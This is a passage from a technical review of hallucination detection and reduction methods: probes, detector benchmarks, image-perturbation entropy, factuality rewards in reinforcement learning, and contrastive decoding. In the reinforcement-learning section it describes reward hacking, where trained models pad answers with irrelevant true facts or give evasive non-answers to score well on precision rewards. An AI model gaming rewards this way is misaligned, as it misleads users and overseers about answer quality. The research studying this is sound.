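They also built a test with known errors. A language model rephrased passages from Wikipedia and inserted 904 false details into 100 texts. The labelling model found 729 of them, or 80.6%. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities it checked in the unaltered parts.

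The labelling model correctly labelled every inserted error that it picked out for checking, but it failed to pick out some. The probes are scored only on entities that the labelling model picked out, so the AUC does not measure whether the probes would catch errors that the model did not pick out.

False alarms at the rate found in the audit could distort comparisons between detectors. Suppose the labelling model checks 100 entities, of which 15 are false. At that rate, it would also flag about 13 of the 85 true ones, so nearly half of the entities labelled as hallucinated would be correct. The rate may be different for text that a model writes naturally.

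Obeso and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, relabel 224 responses, and the probes' AUCs rose by only about 0.01. This suggests the results don't depend much on which of the two models labels the responses. It is weaker evidence that the labels are right, because two models from the same company may make similar mistakes.

Checking entities also misses some errors. A sentence can connect real people and institutions falsely, for instance by saying a scientist was elected to an academy that never admitted them. The labelling model sometimes handles such errors by marking the whole phrase, but Obeso and colleagues list them among the limits of their approach.

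### Which detectors hold up across tasks

Comparing detectors across papers is difficult because each paper uses its own models, prompts and labels. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on the same responses to 17 datasets covering question answering, summaries, mathematics, code, the use of software tools and other tasks. GPT-4o-mini labelled each response as a whole by comparing it with reference answers.

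The table gives AUCs with Llama-3.1-8B for six of the detectors. The SelfCheckGPT result is for the version that looks for contradictions between samples. CCS, SAPLMA and MIND use hidden states.

| Detector | Question answering | Answers from retrieved documents | Summaries | Mathematics | Tool use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.513 | 0.521 | 0.509 | 0.602 |
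| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.708 | 0.644 | 0.783 | 0.832 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.737 | 0.713 | 0.644 | 0.810 | 0.665 |
| CCS | 0.555 | 0.544 | 0.541 | 0.690 | 0.526 |
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.780 | 0.666 | 0.833 | 0.932 |
| MIND | 0.775 | 0.652 | 0.618 | 0.841 | 0.922 |

SAPLMA and MIND perform best. Averaged over all the datasets, SAPLMA scores between 0.73 and 0.78 on the four main models and MIND between 0.74 and 0.76, while semantic entropy scores only 0.58 to 0.62. Access to hidden states isn't enough by itself, since CCS and Inside also have it and do about as badly as semantic entropy. Inside came second in every appendix table of the HalluGuard paper, but in *OpenHalDet*, which lists it as EigenScore, its average with Llama-3.1-8B ranks 13th of 17 entries, two of which are SelfCheckGPT.

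Li, Fang and colleagues train the two probes afresh for each dataset, using 60% of the responses for training and 20% for testing. The probes' success therefore shows that the same method works on many tasks when labelled examples are available, but not that a probe trained on trivia can detect errors in summaries. Obeso and colleagues' transfer test addressed that kind of question.

Semantic entropy may also be better than its scores here suggest. Its AUC on mathematics is 0.509, which is chance level, but Obeso and colleagues got 0.852 with the same model on different mathematics problems. They extracted the final answer from each sampled solution and grouped only those answers. *OpenHalDet* describes no such step, so two solutions that reach the same number by different routes could end up in different groups. It also uses five samples instead of ten and a smaller model to judge whether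 answers mean the same thing. Much of the measure's apparent success on long reasoning may come from reducing each solution to a short answer, which isn't possible for a text like a biography that has no final answer.

Low AUCs also need careful interpretation because Li, Fang and colleagues use the test data to decide whether a high detector score indicates hallucination or accuracy. No AUC can therefore fall below 0.5, and a useless detector will usually have an AUC somewhat above that, especially on small test sets. One code dataset had only 33 test examples for one of the models.

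Summaries were the hardest task overall. No detector reached an AUC of 0.70 on them with any of the four main models, even though the prompt asked for one-sentence summaries. Longer summaries might be harder still, because a single label for the whole response would have to cover many claims.

### Consistent errors about images

Sampling methods can't detect an error that a model makes every time, a problem that already occurs with text. TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, which a model may repeat consistently because it has read them so often. In *OpenHalDet*, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.54 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA across the four main models, while SAPLMA, trained on other questions from the same set, scored 0.75 to 0.86.

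Images make such errors more likely because a model can answer from its language prior without using the picture. Suppose a vision-language model is given a picture of a plate of broccoli with no fork and asked what lies beside the plate. If its prior associates plates with forks, it may answer "a fork" ten times out of ten. The semantic entropy is then 0, the same as if the picture showed a fork.

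One remedy is to change the image slightly as well as resampling the answer. Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025), in *HEDGE*, compare three detectors in this kind of set-up. For each question, the model first gives one answer with almost no randomness, which serves as the baseline. It then gives, in most of their tests, ten more varied answers about the original image and ten about distorted copies. The distortions include rotations of up to 10 degrees, small shifts, changes in brightness and added noise. A program groups all the answers by meaning, and each detector calculates a score from the groups:

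- Semantic entropy uses only the varied answers about the original image.
- RadFlag is the share of those answers that fall outside the baseline answer's group. If the baseline is "fork" and three of the ten varied answers say something else, the score is 0.3.
- VASE, short for vision-amplified semantic entropy, also uses the answers about the distorted images.

VASE starts with the share of answers in each group for the original image, s_clean, and for the distorted copies, s_noisy. It then computes

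VASE = entropy of softmax(s_clean + α(s_clean − s_noisy)),

where softmax turns the adjusted numbers back into positive shares that add up to 1. Gautam and colleagues set α to 1. The adjustment raises the share of answers that are more common when the image is clear and lowers the share of those that become more common when it is distorted.

Suppose seven of the ten answers about the original plate say "fork" and three say "no fork". The ordinary semantic entropy is 0.61. If nine of the ten answers about the distorted images say "fork", the clear image seems to be pulling the model away from its usual guess. The adjusted numbers are then 0.5 and 0.5, and VASE is 0.69, the maximum for two groups. If only five of the distorted answers say "fork", the clear image seems to support that answer, and VASE is lower, at 0.62. (These figures count all answers equally, whereas Gautam and colleagues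 also weight them by probability.)

This helps only if the model's answers vary. If all twenty answers say "fork", there is one group and VASE is 0, so the most consistent errors still go undetected. A single "no fork" among the distorted answers would raise the score to 0.54. Mild distortions may not produce even one such answer, because the plate remains easy to see. Removing the image would be a stronger test of whether the model uses it.

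### Results on medical images

Gautam and colleagues tested the detectors on 451 questions about radiology images and 500 about endoscopy images, with three vision-language models. Another language model compared the answers with reference answers and labeled which were hallucinated. In the best configuration, with Qwen2.5-VL on the endoscopy questions, VASE had an AUC of 0.891, semantic entropy 0.876 and RadFlag 0.853. Gautam and colleagues say that differences of 0.01 to 0.02 may be noise, so VASE's lead over semantic entropy may be noise too.

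The benefit of distorting the image depends on the model. With Med-Gemma, VASE beat semantic entropy in all 32 comparisons across datasets, prompts and ways of grouping the answers, by up to 0.075. With LLaVA-Med, VASE did worse than semantic entropy in 14 of 16 comparisons when a model that judges implication grouped the answers. Med-Gemma's hallucinations were also generally the hardest to detect, and on the endoscopy questions its AUCs were often below 0.65 even with VASE.

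VASE has a clear advantage when few answers are sampled. With only one sampled answer about the original image, semantic entropy is always 0 and its AUC is 0.5. With one more answer about a distorted copy of the image, VASE reached an AUC between 0.59 and 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL on the radiology questions. All three detectors improved as the number of answers of each kind rose to about 10 or 15, and gained little after that.

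Detection also got worse with longer answers on the radiology questions. In one configuration with Qwen2.5-VL, the AUC of semantic entropy fell from 0.776 when the model answered in short phrases to 0.706 when the prompt asked for a sentence. The AUC of VASE fell less, from 0.767 to 0.728.

These answers are still far shorter than the radiology reports for which RadFlag was originally developed. A report contains many findings, so a detector has to compare each one with other sampled reports instead of assigning the whole text to a group. If another report doesn't mention a finding, the model may be unsure about it or may just have left it out. Reports also contain many routine statements, such as that the lungs are clear. A model could write this in every sample because it appears in most reports, and a consistency check would then accept it even for a patient with pneumonia. Gautam and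 colleagues' results don't show how often this happens, since their prompts asked for concise answers, and *OpenHalDet* does not cover images.

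## Reinforcement learning moved from checkable answers to long factual writing

Obeso and colleagues used a detector's scores to stop a model in the middle of an answer. Reinforcement learning uses scores, called rewards, to change the model itself. Developers use it to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Most of this training uses mathematics and programming problems, because their answers are easy to check. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) extended the training to long factual answers in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, first posted in August 2025 and revised in July 2026.

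### Why a long answer has no exact reward

The answer to a mathematics problem is usually a number or a formula, so a program can compare it with the reference answer and return 1 or 0. For code, the program runs tests. These checks are fast and give the same result every time, but incorrect code can still pass a weak set of tests.

A biography of Einstein has no reference answer to grade it against. Checking it claim by claim relies on language models and a search engine, which can all make mistakes, and doesn't penalize omissions. Chen and colleagues also decided against simply asking a language model whether the whole answer is accurate, because that model can hallucinate too.

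These flaws matter more in training than in testing, because a model trained on a flawed test learns to produce more of the answers that the test overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking. If the reward is factual precision, a model can hack it by stating only one safe fact. A model could also score well on both precision and detail by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question, even when the article is irrelevant.

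Checking answers was also too slow. Chen and colleagues checked claims with VeriScore, which searches the web for evidence, and the original version took about two minutes per answer. At that rate, checking the roughly 16,000 answers needed for training (four for each of 4,000 prompts) one after another would have taken 22 days. They ran the steps in parallel, which cut the time to under five seconds per answer.

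### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

The reward for an answer in the correct format is

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW.

T is the number of claims VeriScore finds in the answer, and F is the number it finds support for. The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second term rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each extra claim worth less than the one before. W, the relevance term, is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one written by the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

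Suppose one answer makes 10 claims, all supported, and another makes 50 claims, of which 40 are supported. Without the relevance term, their rewards are:

| Answer | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 of 10 claims supported | 0.909 | 0.933 | 1.149 |
| 40 of 50 claims supported | 0.784 | 0.821 | 1.156 |

At λ = 0.1, the answer with ten unsupported claims gets the higher reward instead. The value of λ therefore sets how many extra true claims make up for a false one, and the right value for a travel guide would probably be wrong for a medical leaflet. Rewards for math answers don't involve this choice.

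Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that the added 1 in the denominator has the side effect of discouraging very short answers. This happens even at λ = 0. If every claim is supported, the first term is 0.5 for an answer with one claim, 0.91 for ten and 0.98 for fifty.

For each prompt, the training program averages the rewards of the four answers and subtracts that average from each reward. It then raises the probability of the answers that scored above the average and lowers the probability of the others. This compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so the model is not penalised when a hard prompt lowers all four rewards.

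### What each part of the reward changed

Chen and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that does not normally write long reasoning. They first trained it on 3,000 examples of reasoning followed by an answer, each the most precise of ten attempts by the model itself. Then they applied reinforcement learning with different versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six benchmarks of long factual answers, including LongFact and biographies. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

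| Reward | λ | μ | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
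| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding only precision raised precision by almost 25 points. The answers also contained more supported claims, so the model was not simply saying less. Yet the judge preferred the original model's answers more often than not. Adding the detail term improved both precision and detail, but the trained model's win rate fell further, to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues found that the model had padded its answers with general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

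When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored highly on precision and detail but did not tell the user what Wildes had done, such as defending John Lennon against deportation.

Adding the relevance term brought the win rate back above 50% and lowered precision by less than two points compared with rewarding precision alone. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model. It sets λ = 0, so the 23% rise in supported claims happened without the detail term in their formula. Preference training on fixed pairs of answers reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%.

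Training raised precision on biographies from 25.9% to 47.1%, a large gain, but more than half the claims in a typical biography still lacked support.

Chen and colleagues did not have people check these results, citing the cost, which an earlier estimate put at $4 per answer. They used different models in training and testing to check claims and compare answers, so the trained model probably didn't just learn the quirks of one judge. But training and testing followed the same claim-checking procedure, so a weakness in it, such as giving credit for irrelevant facts, would inflate the scores in both. The only safeguard against that is the win rate, which also comes from a language model.

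### An independent rerun

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues reported retraining the same base model with this reward. They could run only 400 training steps, about 11% of the original number, and they trained a small adapter instead of the whole model. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on fact-seeking user requests, compared with 21.2 and 19.5 in Chen and colleagues' original paper. The number of supported claims fell slightly on both, whereas the original paper had reported a rise. The rerun used too little training to confirm or refute the published gains.

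The reward can favor evasive answers. Asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model replied that it had no information about him and then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. This earned 0.93 on the precision term. A biography with 12 of its 20 claims supported would earn 0.57, and winning the relevance comparison would add only 0.1, so the evasive answer would still score higher. The model that wrote it was trained in a first run without the relevance term, but a second run with the full reward gave very similar results.

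It is less clear whether training makes such padding more common. Biographies from the second run contained about 1.1 true but irrelevant claims on average, compared with about 1.4 for the untrained model. However, 400 steps may have been too few for the reward to increase padding.

Amatya and colleagues also tested the retrained model on short questions, where the results were much worse. On SimpleQA, the share of questions the model got wrong rose from 15% to 53% after retraining, while the share it declined fell from 81% to 41%. Nearly all of this change came from the initial training on examples, before reinforcement learning began. Those examples were all long answers, which may have taught the model to answer even when it didn't know.

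### Training on short and long answers together

One response is to train on short-form and long-form questions together, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (December 2025) did in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. On short-form questions, a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0.1 and a wrong answer scores 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know" whenever the guess has more than a 10% chance of being right. The short-form questions include mathematics problems, a quarter of which have no solution.

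For long answers, the reward is 1 if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise. A language model then deducts up to 0.2 for answers that contain little information, and another 0.2 for formatting errors. A bare but accurate answer scores 0.8, while a rich answer with one error scores 0. If the model is sure the bare answer is correct, a richer one has a higher expected reward only when it has more than an 80% chance of containing no errors. With 20 independent claims, each would need to be about 98.9% likely to be right. Few small models are that reliable, so the reward still favours short answers.

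The table gives results for Qwen3-4B in the version where the reward also covers a summary of the model's reasoning. The number of supported claims is the number of claims multiplied by the share supported.

| Test | Claims per answer | Share supported | Supported claims per answer | Answers without errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about a supplied document | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 | 47.1% → 79.4% |
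| Biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 | 5.0% → 44.2% |
| LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 | 38.0% → 73.0% |

The model made far fewer false claims on all three tests. It also made fewer true claims on two of them, with a drop of almost half on questions about a document. The number of true claims did not fall on biographies, but for MiMo-7B, the other model that Wang and colleagues trained, the number of supported claims fell on all three tests.

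The last column counts refusals as answers without errors because they contain no claims. Wang and colleagues found that the trained Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the biography requests, so refusals could account for around 30 of the 44 points. Declining to write about an unfamiliar person is often the right choice, but it is different from writing an accurate biography.

On short questions, the share of wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% on TriviaQA, and accuracy rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. On SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, but accuracy also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%. Most of the drop in wrong answers on both benchmarks came from the model declining to answer more often. Whether it declines may also depend on the wording of the prompt. In a separate experiment, half the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. Without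 that instruction in the test prompts, the model recognised none of the unanswerable questions.

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to stop the answers from shrinking. They first rewarded the model when a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's. This barely changed the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the shorter ones. They then rewarded the number of claims directly. The answers grew longer but were less accurate than those from the other versions on all three long-answer tests.

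### Rewarding specific key points

A count of claims treats every fact as equally useful. Much the same group took a different approach in August 2026, when Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) published *From Refuse to Richness*. For each question, two language models independently list the points that a good answer should cover, and a third merges the lists. Some points are required and others are optional. The coverage score is

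coverage = 0.8 × (required points covered ÷ all required points)

until the answer covers every required point. After that it is

coverage = 0.8 + 0.2 × (optional points covered ÷ all optional points).

An answer that covers 7 of 10 required points scores 0.56, however many optional points it includes. An answer that covers all 10 and half the optional points scores 0.9. General facts about immigration law would get no credit on a question about Leon Wildes unless they were on the list.

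Wang and colleagues compared several rewards on two small models and averaged the results over four tests of long answers. "Fully supported" is the share of answers in which every factual sentence has support.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B: fully supported | Coverage | Factual sentences | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: fully supported | Coverage | Factual sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
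| None (original model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Support, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 | 49.6% | 0.223 | 8.9 |
| Key points only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 |
| Support, key points and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |

Rewarding support alone made answers better supported but less informative. Rewarding key points alone more than doubled the number of factual sentences on Qwen3-4B, but fewer than one answer in ten was fully supported. The model in the last row, trained with weights of 0.5 for support, 0.4 for key points and 0.1 for relevance, improved on the original model in both respects.

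The row for support, detail and relevance uses a modified version of Chen and colleagues' reward. It replaces their precision term with the all-or-nothing measure of support and sets λ to 0.1, the setting at which their own model's win rate had fallen below 50%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how their preferred version would perform. The coverage scores also favour the rewards that include key points, because the tests measure coverage with lists made in the same way.

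The gains depend on whether the model is given the facts or has to recall them. When Qwen3-4B answered from a supplied document, the last reward in the table raised the share of fully supported answers from about 44% to 58%, and coverage from 0.60 to 0.75. When it wrote biographies from memory, the same reward lowered the share from about 10% to zero. Measured coverage fell from 0.39 to about 0.04 under every reward, a drop so uniform that the original model's figure may be wrong. Even if it is, no reward improved the biographies. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited knowledge of the people. A reward based on a list of key points can encourage a model to give someone's birthplace, but a model that doesn't know the birthplace can only omit it or guess.

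Ryu, Kim and colleagues (October 2026) studied the danger of rewarding coverage alone in more detail in *Eat Your Precision*. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with a reward for covering key points, coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but answers became almost four times as long and the win rate against the original model was 3.1%.

Their remedy changes what precision means. A sentence counts towards it only if it is both correct and necessary. Each key point carries one unit of credit, which the sentences that address it share equally. Four sentences that repeat the same point get a quarter each, and a true sentence about something else gets none. Sentences with too little credit count as unnecessary. The reward combines this precision P with coverage R as

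2PR/(P + R),

which stays low if either one is low. A padded answer in which one sentence in twenty is necessary and correct has P = 0.05, so its reward cannot exceed 0.1.

With this reward, coverage was 32.5% and the win rate rose to 68.0%. Precision by the new definition was 53.2%, compared with 25.5% when Ryu and colleagues rewarded coverage alone. Rewarding a simple average of P and R gave coverage of only 26.2%, because the model could make up for missing content with higher precision.

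This addresses both brevity and irrelevance, but it relies on a language model to judge whether each sentence is correct. Ryu and colleagues do not describe any search for evidence. Their judge's correctness verdicts correlated at 0.70 with the majority verdict of three stronger models, which leaves room for errors that training could exploit.

### Whether reasoning training increases hallucination

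Before training their own model, Chen and colleagues tested two well-known reasoning models and a non-reasoning counterpart of each on the same six benchmarks.

| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 |

The reasoning models were less precise on every benchmark, but their answers still won 55.0% (R1) and 68.0% (QwQ) of the comparisons judged by GPT-4o. A high win rate therefore doesn't show that a model's answers are accurate.

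Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, go further and argue that reinforcement learning for reasoning causes the increase. They compared six pairs of models on three question-answering tests and found more hallucination in the reasoning models. Two of the pairs are in the table. In the other four, the reasoning model had learned by imitating text written by DeepSeek-R1, without large-scale reinforcement learning of its own. Those four pairs may show an effect of learning to write long reasoning, but they can't isolate an effect of the reward.

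Li and Ng also analyze mathematically a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability p, the variance of the training signal, relative to the square of its average, is (1 − p)/p. That is 1 when p is 50% and 99 when p is 1%, so learning is very noisy on hard questions. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never receives a reward, so it has no training signal to change its answer. These points help explain why training might fail to correct an error, but not why a model would make more errors than before. Li and Ng argue that errors can increase because the model must vary its answers to find the right ones, which raises the risk of false statements. But their proof assumes a minimum level of variety and does not derive it from the reward.

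*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, sets out what evidence would establish such a trade-off. One specified change must improve reasoning by more than a margin chosen in advance and reduce factual reliability by more than a chosen margin. If the change is to training, both models must start from the same base and the other training choices must be controlled. If the change is to how the model runs, such as giving it more time to think, the model must stay the same. Both versions must be tested on the same questions by the same evaluators.

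Yu and colleagues checked 58 sources against this standard, 34 from their collection and 24 from further searches. None met it, even without the requirements for margins and for reporting statistical uncertainty. They stress that this leaves the question open, since a lack of properly matched comparisons is not evidence that reasoning training is harmless.

Chen and colleagues' pairs meet only part of the standard. All four models answered the same prompts and were scored with the same tools. But the models in each pair differ in their training data, rewards and other choices, any of which could have caused the gap. Chen and colleagues also didn't measure how much better the reasoning models were at reasoning. Finally, QwQ's answers contained 25% more supported claims than Qwen 2.5's, and precision tends to fall as answers get longer, so length may explain part of the gap between them. Length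 is a less likely explanation for the gap between R1 and V3, because R1 gave fewer supported claims.

How a reasoning system is trained seems to affect its factual accuracy. Yu and colleagues describe a study of 12 reasoning systems and their counterparts on two sets of factual questions. All four systems that learned from examples before reinforcement learning improved on both sets, while the three trained by reinforcement learning alone got worse on TriviaQA.

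Reasoning and factual reliability can also improve together. When Wang and colleagues trained MiMo-7B on short and long answers in 2025, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 49.2% to 65.0%, and its share of wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 51.1% to 14.2%. Because the training rewarded mathematics, accuracy and refusals together, we can't tell how rewarding mathematics alone would affect the biographies a model writes. Testing that would require training two copies of one base model, with the mathematical reward as the only difference, and comparing biographies with the same amount of detail.

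## Contrastive decoding moved from text to images

Unlike reinforcement learning, contrastive decoding needs no training. At each token, it compares the model's scores with scores from a weaker source. Researchers first used it to improve long passages of text, then adapted it to reduce hallucination about images. Several later studies tested whether the adapted version works for the reason its designers gave.

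### The text original

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, wanted a language model to continue a passage without wandering off topic or repeating itself. Searching for the most probable text tends to produce repetition, while sampling tends to drift. Small models have these faults more often than large ones. The method therefore runs a large "expert" model and a small "amateur" model, for example with 13 billion and 125 million parameters, and scores each candidate token as

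score = log p_expert − log p_amateur.

In one example, the text has already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii, and the expert tends to repeat them. The expert gives the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1, but contrastive decoding selects it because the amateur gives it a much lower probability.

Subtraction alone can score implausible tokens too high and obvious ones too low. In the same example, the nonsense token "NetMessage" has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the expert and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the amateur, and the ratio between them is so large that it gets the highest score. The models write "unicorn" as "unic" followed by "orn", and after "unic" both give "orn" a probability of about 0.99. The score for "orn" is therefore almost zero, even though it is the only sensible choice.

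Li and colleagues dealt with both problems by adding a plausibility constraint. A token remains a candidate only if

p_expert(token) ≥ β × p_expert(most probable token),

with β set to 0.1. "NetMessage" falls far below this threshold, and after "unic" only "orn" passes it.

Human judges preferred text from contrastive decoding for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that samples only from the more probable tokens. The evaluation covered fluency, coherence and variety, but did not test whether the method reduces false statements.

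### The same model with a noisy image

In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) replaced the amateur with the same vision-language model given a noisy copy of the image. They reasoned that a model given an unclear image will rely more on its language prior. In their example, as they add noise to a picture of a black banana, the model assigns less probability to "black" and more to "yellow" and "green". Subtracting the noisy-image scores should then remove the prior's influence and leave what the model learned from the picture.

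If z is a token's score with the clear image and z* is its score with the noisy one, the new score is

(1 + α)z − αz* = z + α(z − z*).

The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. Leng and colleagues set α to 1, which makes the new score 2z − z*. They also kept the plausibility constraint, with β = 0.1, and applied it to the probabilities from the clear image.

Contrastive decoding raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.3% to 87.7% on the part of POPE, a yes-or-no benchmark, that uses COCO photographs and randomly chosen absent objects. Leng and colleagues also had GPT-4V rate longer answers to 60 questions, and the average accuracy rating rose from 3.23 to 4.15 out of 10.

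Both comparisons used direct sampling as the baseline. With sampling, a model that is 80% sure of the right answer to a yes-or-no question still gives the wrong one a fifth of the time. Greedy decoding avoids this by always taking the most probable token. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) reports 83.6% with sampling and 87.1% with greedy decoding on the same part of POPE, so greedy decoding gives most of the gain without a second image.

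### A yes-or-no example

Suppose a picture shows a plate of broccoli and no fork, and the model is asked whether there is a fork. With the clear image, the model slightly favours "yes", the wrong answer. The table shows two ways it might respond to the noisy copy, with α = 1.

| | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | Probability of "yes" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear image | 1.2 | 1.0 | 55% |
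| Noisy image, case A: the model guesses that plates come with forks | 2.0 | 0.8 | 77% |
| Result in case A | 0.4 | 1.2 | 31% |
| Noisy image, case B: the model can't make out any objects | 0.2 | 1.5 | 21% |
| Result in case B | 2.2 | 0.5 | 85% |

In case A the method works as intended. The noise strengthens the language prior, and the subtraction changes the answer to "no". In case B the noise makes the model more inclined to answer "no", so the subtraction pushes the answer towards "yes" and strengthens the hallucination.

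The plausibility constraint has a separate effect that doesn't depend on the noisy image. Yin and colleagues describe a question about a cell phone for which the model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. With β set to 0.1, the threshold is a tenth of 91.2%, or 9.12%, so the constraint removes "yes". Without the constraint, sampling would have given that wrong answer 8.8% of the time. When there are only two options, the same β removes the less likely one whenever its probability is below 1/11, or about 9.1%.

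### More "yes" answers on POPE

Yin and colleagues tested the visual method with greedy decoding, which removes the advantage of the constraint. They also invented two sham methods that make "yes" more likely without addressing hallucination. One adds to the prompt a request to answer "yes" if possible. The other answers "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close.

The table gives their results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B on two parts of POPE. The second part uses GQA, another image collection, and asks about absent objects that often appear with those in the picture. The "false yes" columns show how often the model answered "yes" when the object was absent. These rates can be calculated from the other two figures because half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present.

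| Decoding | COCO random: accuracy | "Yes" answers | False "yes" | GQA adversarial: accuracy | "Yes" answers | False "yes" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 2.1% | 80.9% | 54.0% | 23.1% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6% | 46.4% | 7.8% | 78.0% | 63.3% | 35.3% |
| Sham: prompt asks for "yes" | 87.6% | 40.2% | 2.6% | 80.5% | 55.9% | 25.4% |
| Sham: "yes" when close | 89.6% | 44.2% | 4.6% | 76.4% | 65.9% | 39.5% |

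With greedy decoding, the model answered "yes" too rarely on the COCO questions. The visual method raised accuracy by 1.5 points because the model recognised more of the objects that were present, but it also almost quadrupled the rate of false "yes" answers, the hallucination POPE was designed to detect. On the GQA questions, the model already answered "yes" too often, and the same shift toward "yes" lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. The COCO gain also depends on which questions are used. Averaged over all three kinds of absent object, accuracy was 85.5% with greedy decoding and 85.6% with the visual method.

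Case B in the example seems to be the usual one. When Yin and colleagues gave the model only the noisy COCO images, it answered "yes" to 28.2% of the questions. They argue that noise mostly makes the model overlook things. When they asked how many uncut fruits were in a picture, the model answered four for the clear image, then three, two and none as they added noise.

The second sham method beat the visual method on the COCO questions, with fewer false "yes" answers, but lost even more accuracy on the GQA questions. With a larger LLaVA model, both sham methods beat the visual method on the COCO questions, scoring 90.2% and 90.0% against its 89.2%.

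Yin and colleagues also applied the plausibility constraint alone to ordinary sampling. They conclude that it accounts for nearly all of the full method's gain over sampling, but this holds for only some parts of POPE. On the GQA questions in the table, the constraint alone added 1.2 points and the full method 1.3, while on the COCO questions they added 1.8 and 4.2. The remaining gain came with a rise in "yes" answers from 39.8% to 46.4%.

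Since a sham method gets the same score, we can't use the score to determine why a method works. The visual method may still correct some hallucinations while creating others by making the model more likely to answer "yes" in general. To find out, we would need to look at which answers it changes.

### Whether the correction targets hallucinations

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, examined this with LLaVA-v1.5-7B on 9,000 COCO questions from POPE. With greedy decoding, the model answered "yes" correctly 3,453 times and incorrectly about 257 times. For each of these answers, they measured how far the subtraction moved the balance between "yes" and "no".

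A method that targets hallucination should push false "yes" answers towards "no" more than it pushes correct "yes" answers. On this test the visual method had an AUC of 0.523 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.55), and the interval includes chance. The subtraction raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.32 on average for the hallucinations and 3.60 for the correct answers. It pushed 96.5% of the hallucinations further towards "yes".

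The model had the information needed for a selective correction. A linear probe at layer 8 of 32 predicted whether the object was present, with an AUC of 0.958. But some of this information was also available with the noisy image as input, so the subtraction partly cancelled it out.

A result near chance could also mean the test was too weak to find an effect. Bendre and colleagues checked this by building an artificial correction that does target hallucinations, and the test gave it an AUC of 0.885. They also calculated that the test would have detected a selective effect 24 times smaller than the visual method's average adjustment.

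Their next control replaced the subtraction with a constant added to the score of "yes" on every question, regardless of the image. The best constant raised accuracy from 85.49% with greedy decoding to 86.86%, while the visual method scored 85.04%.

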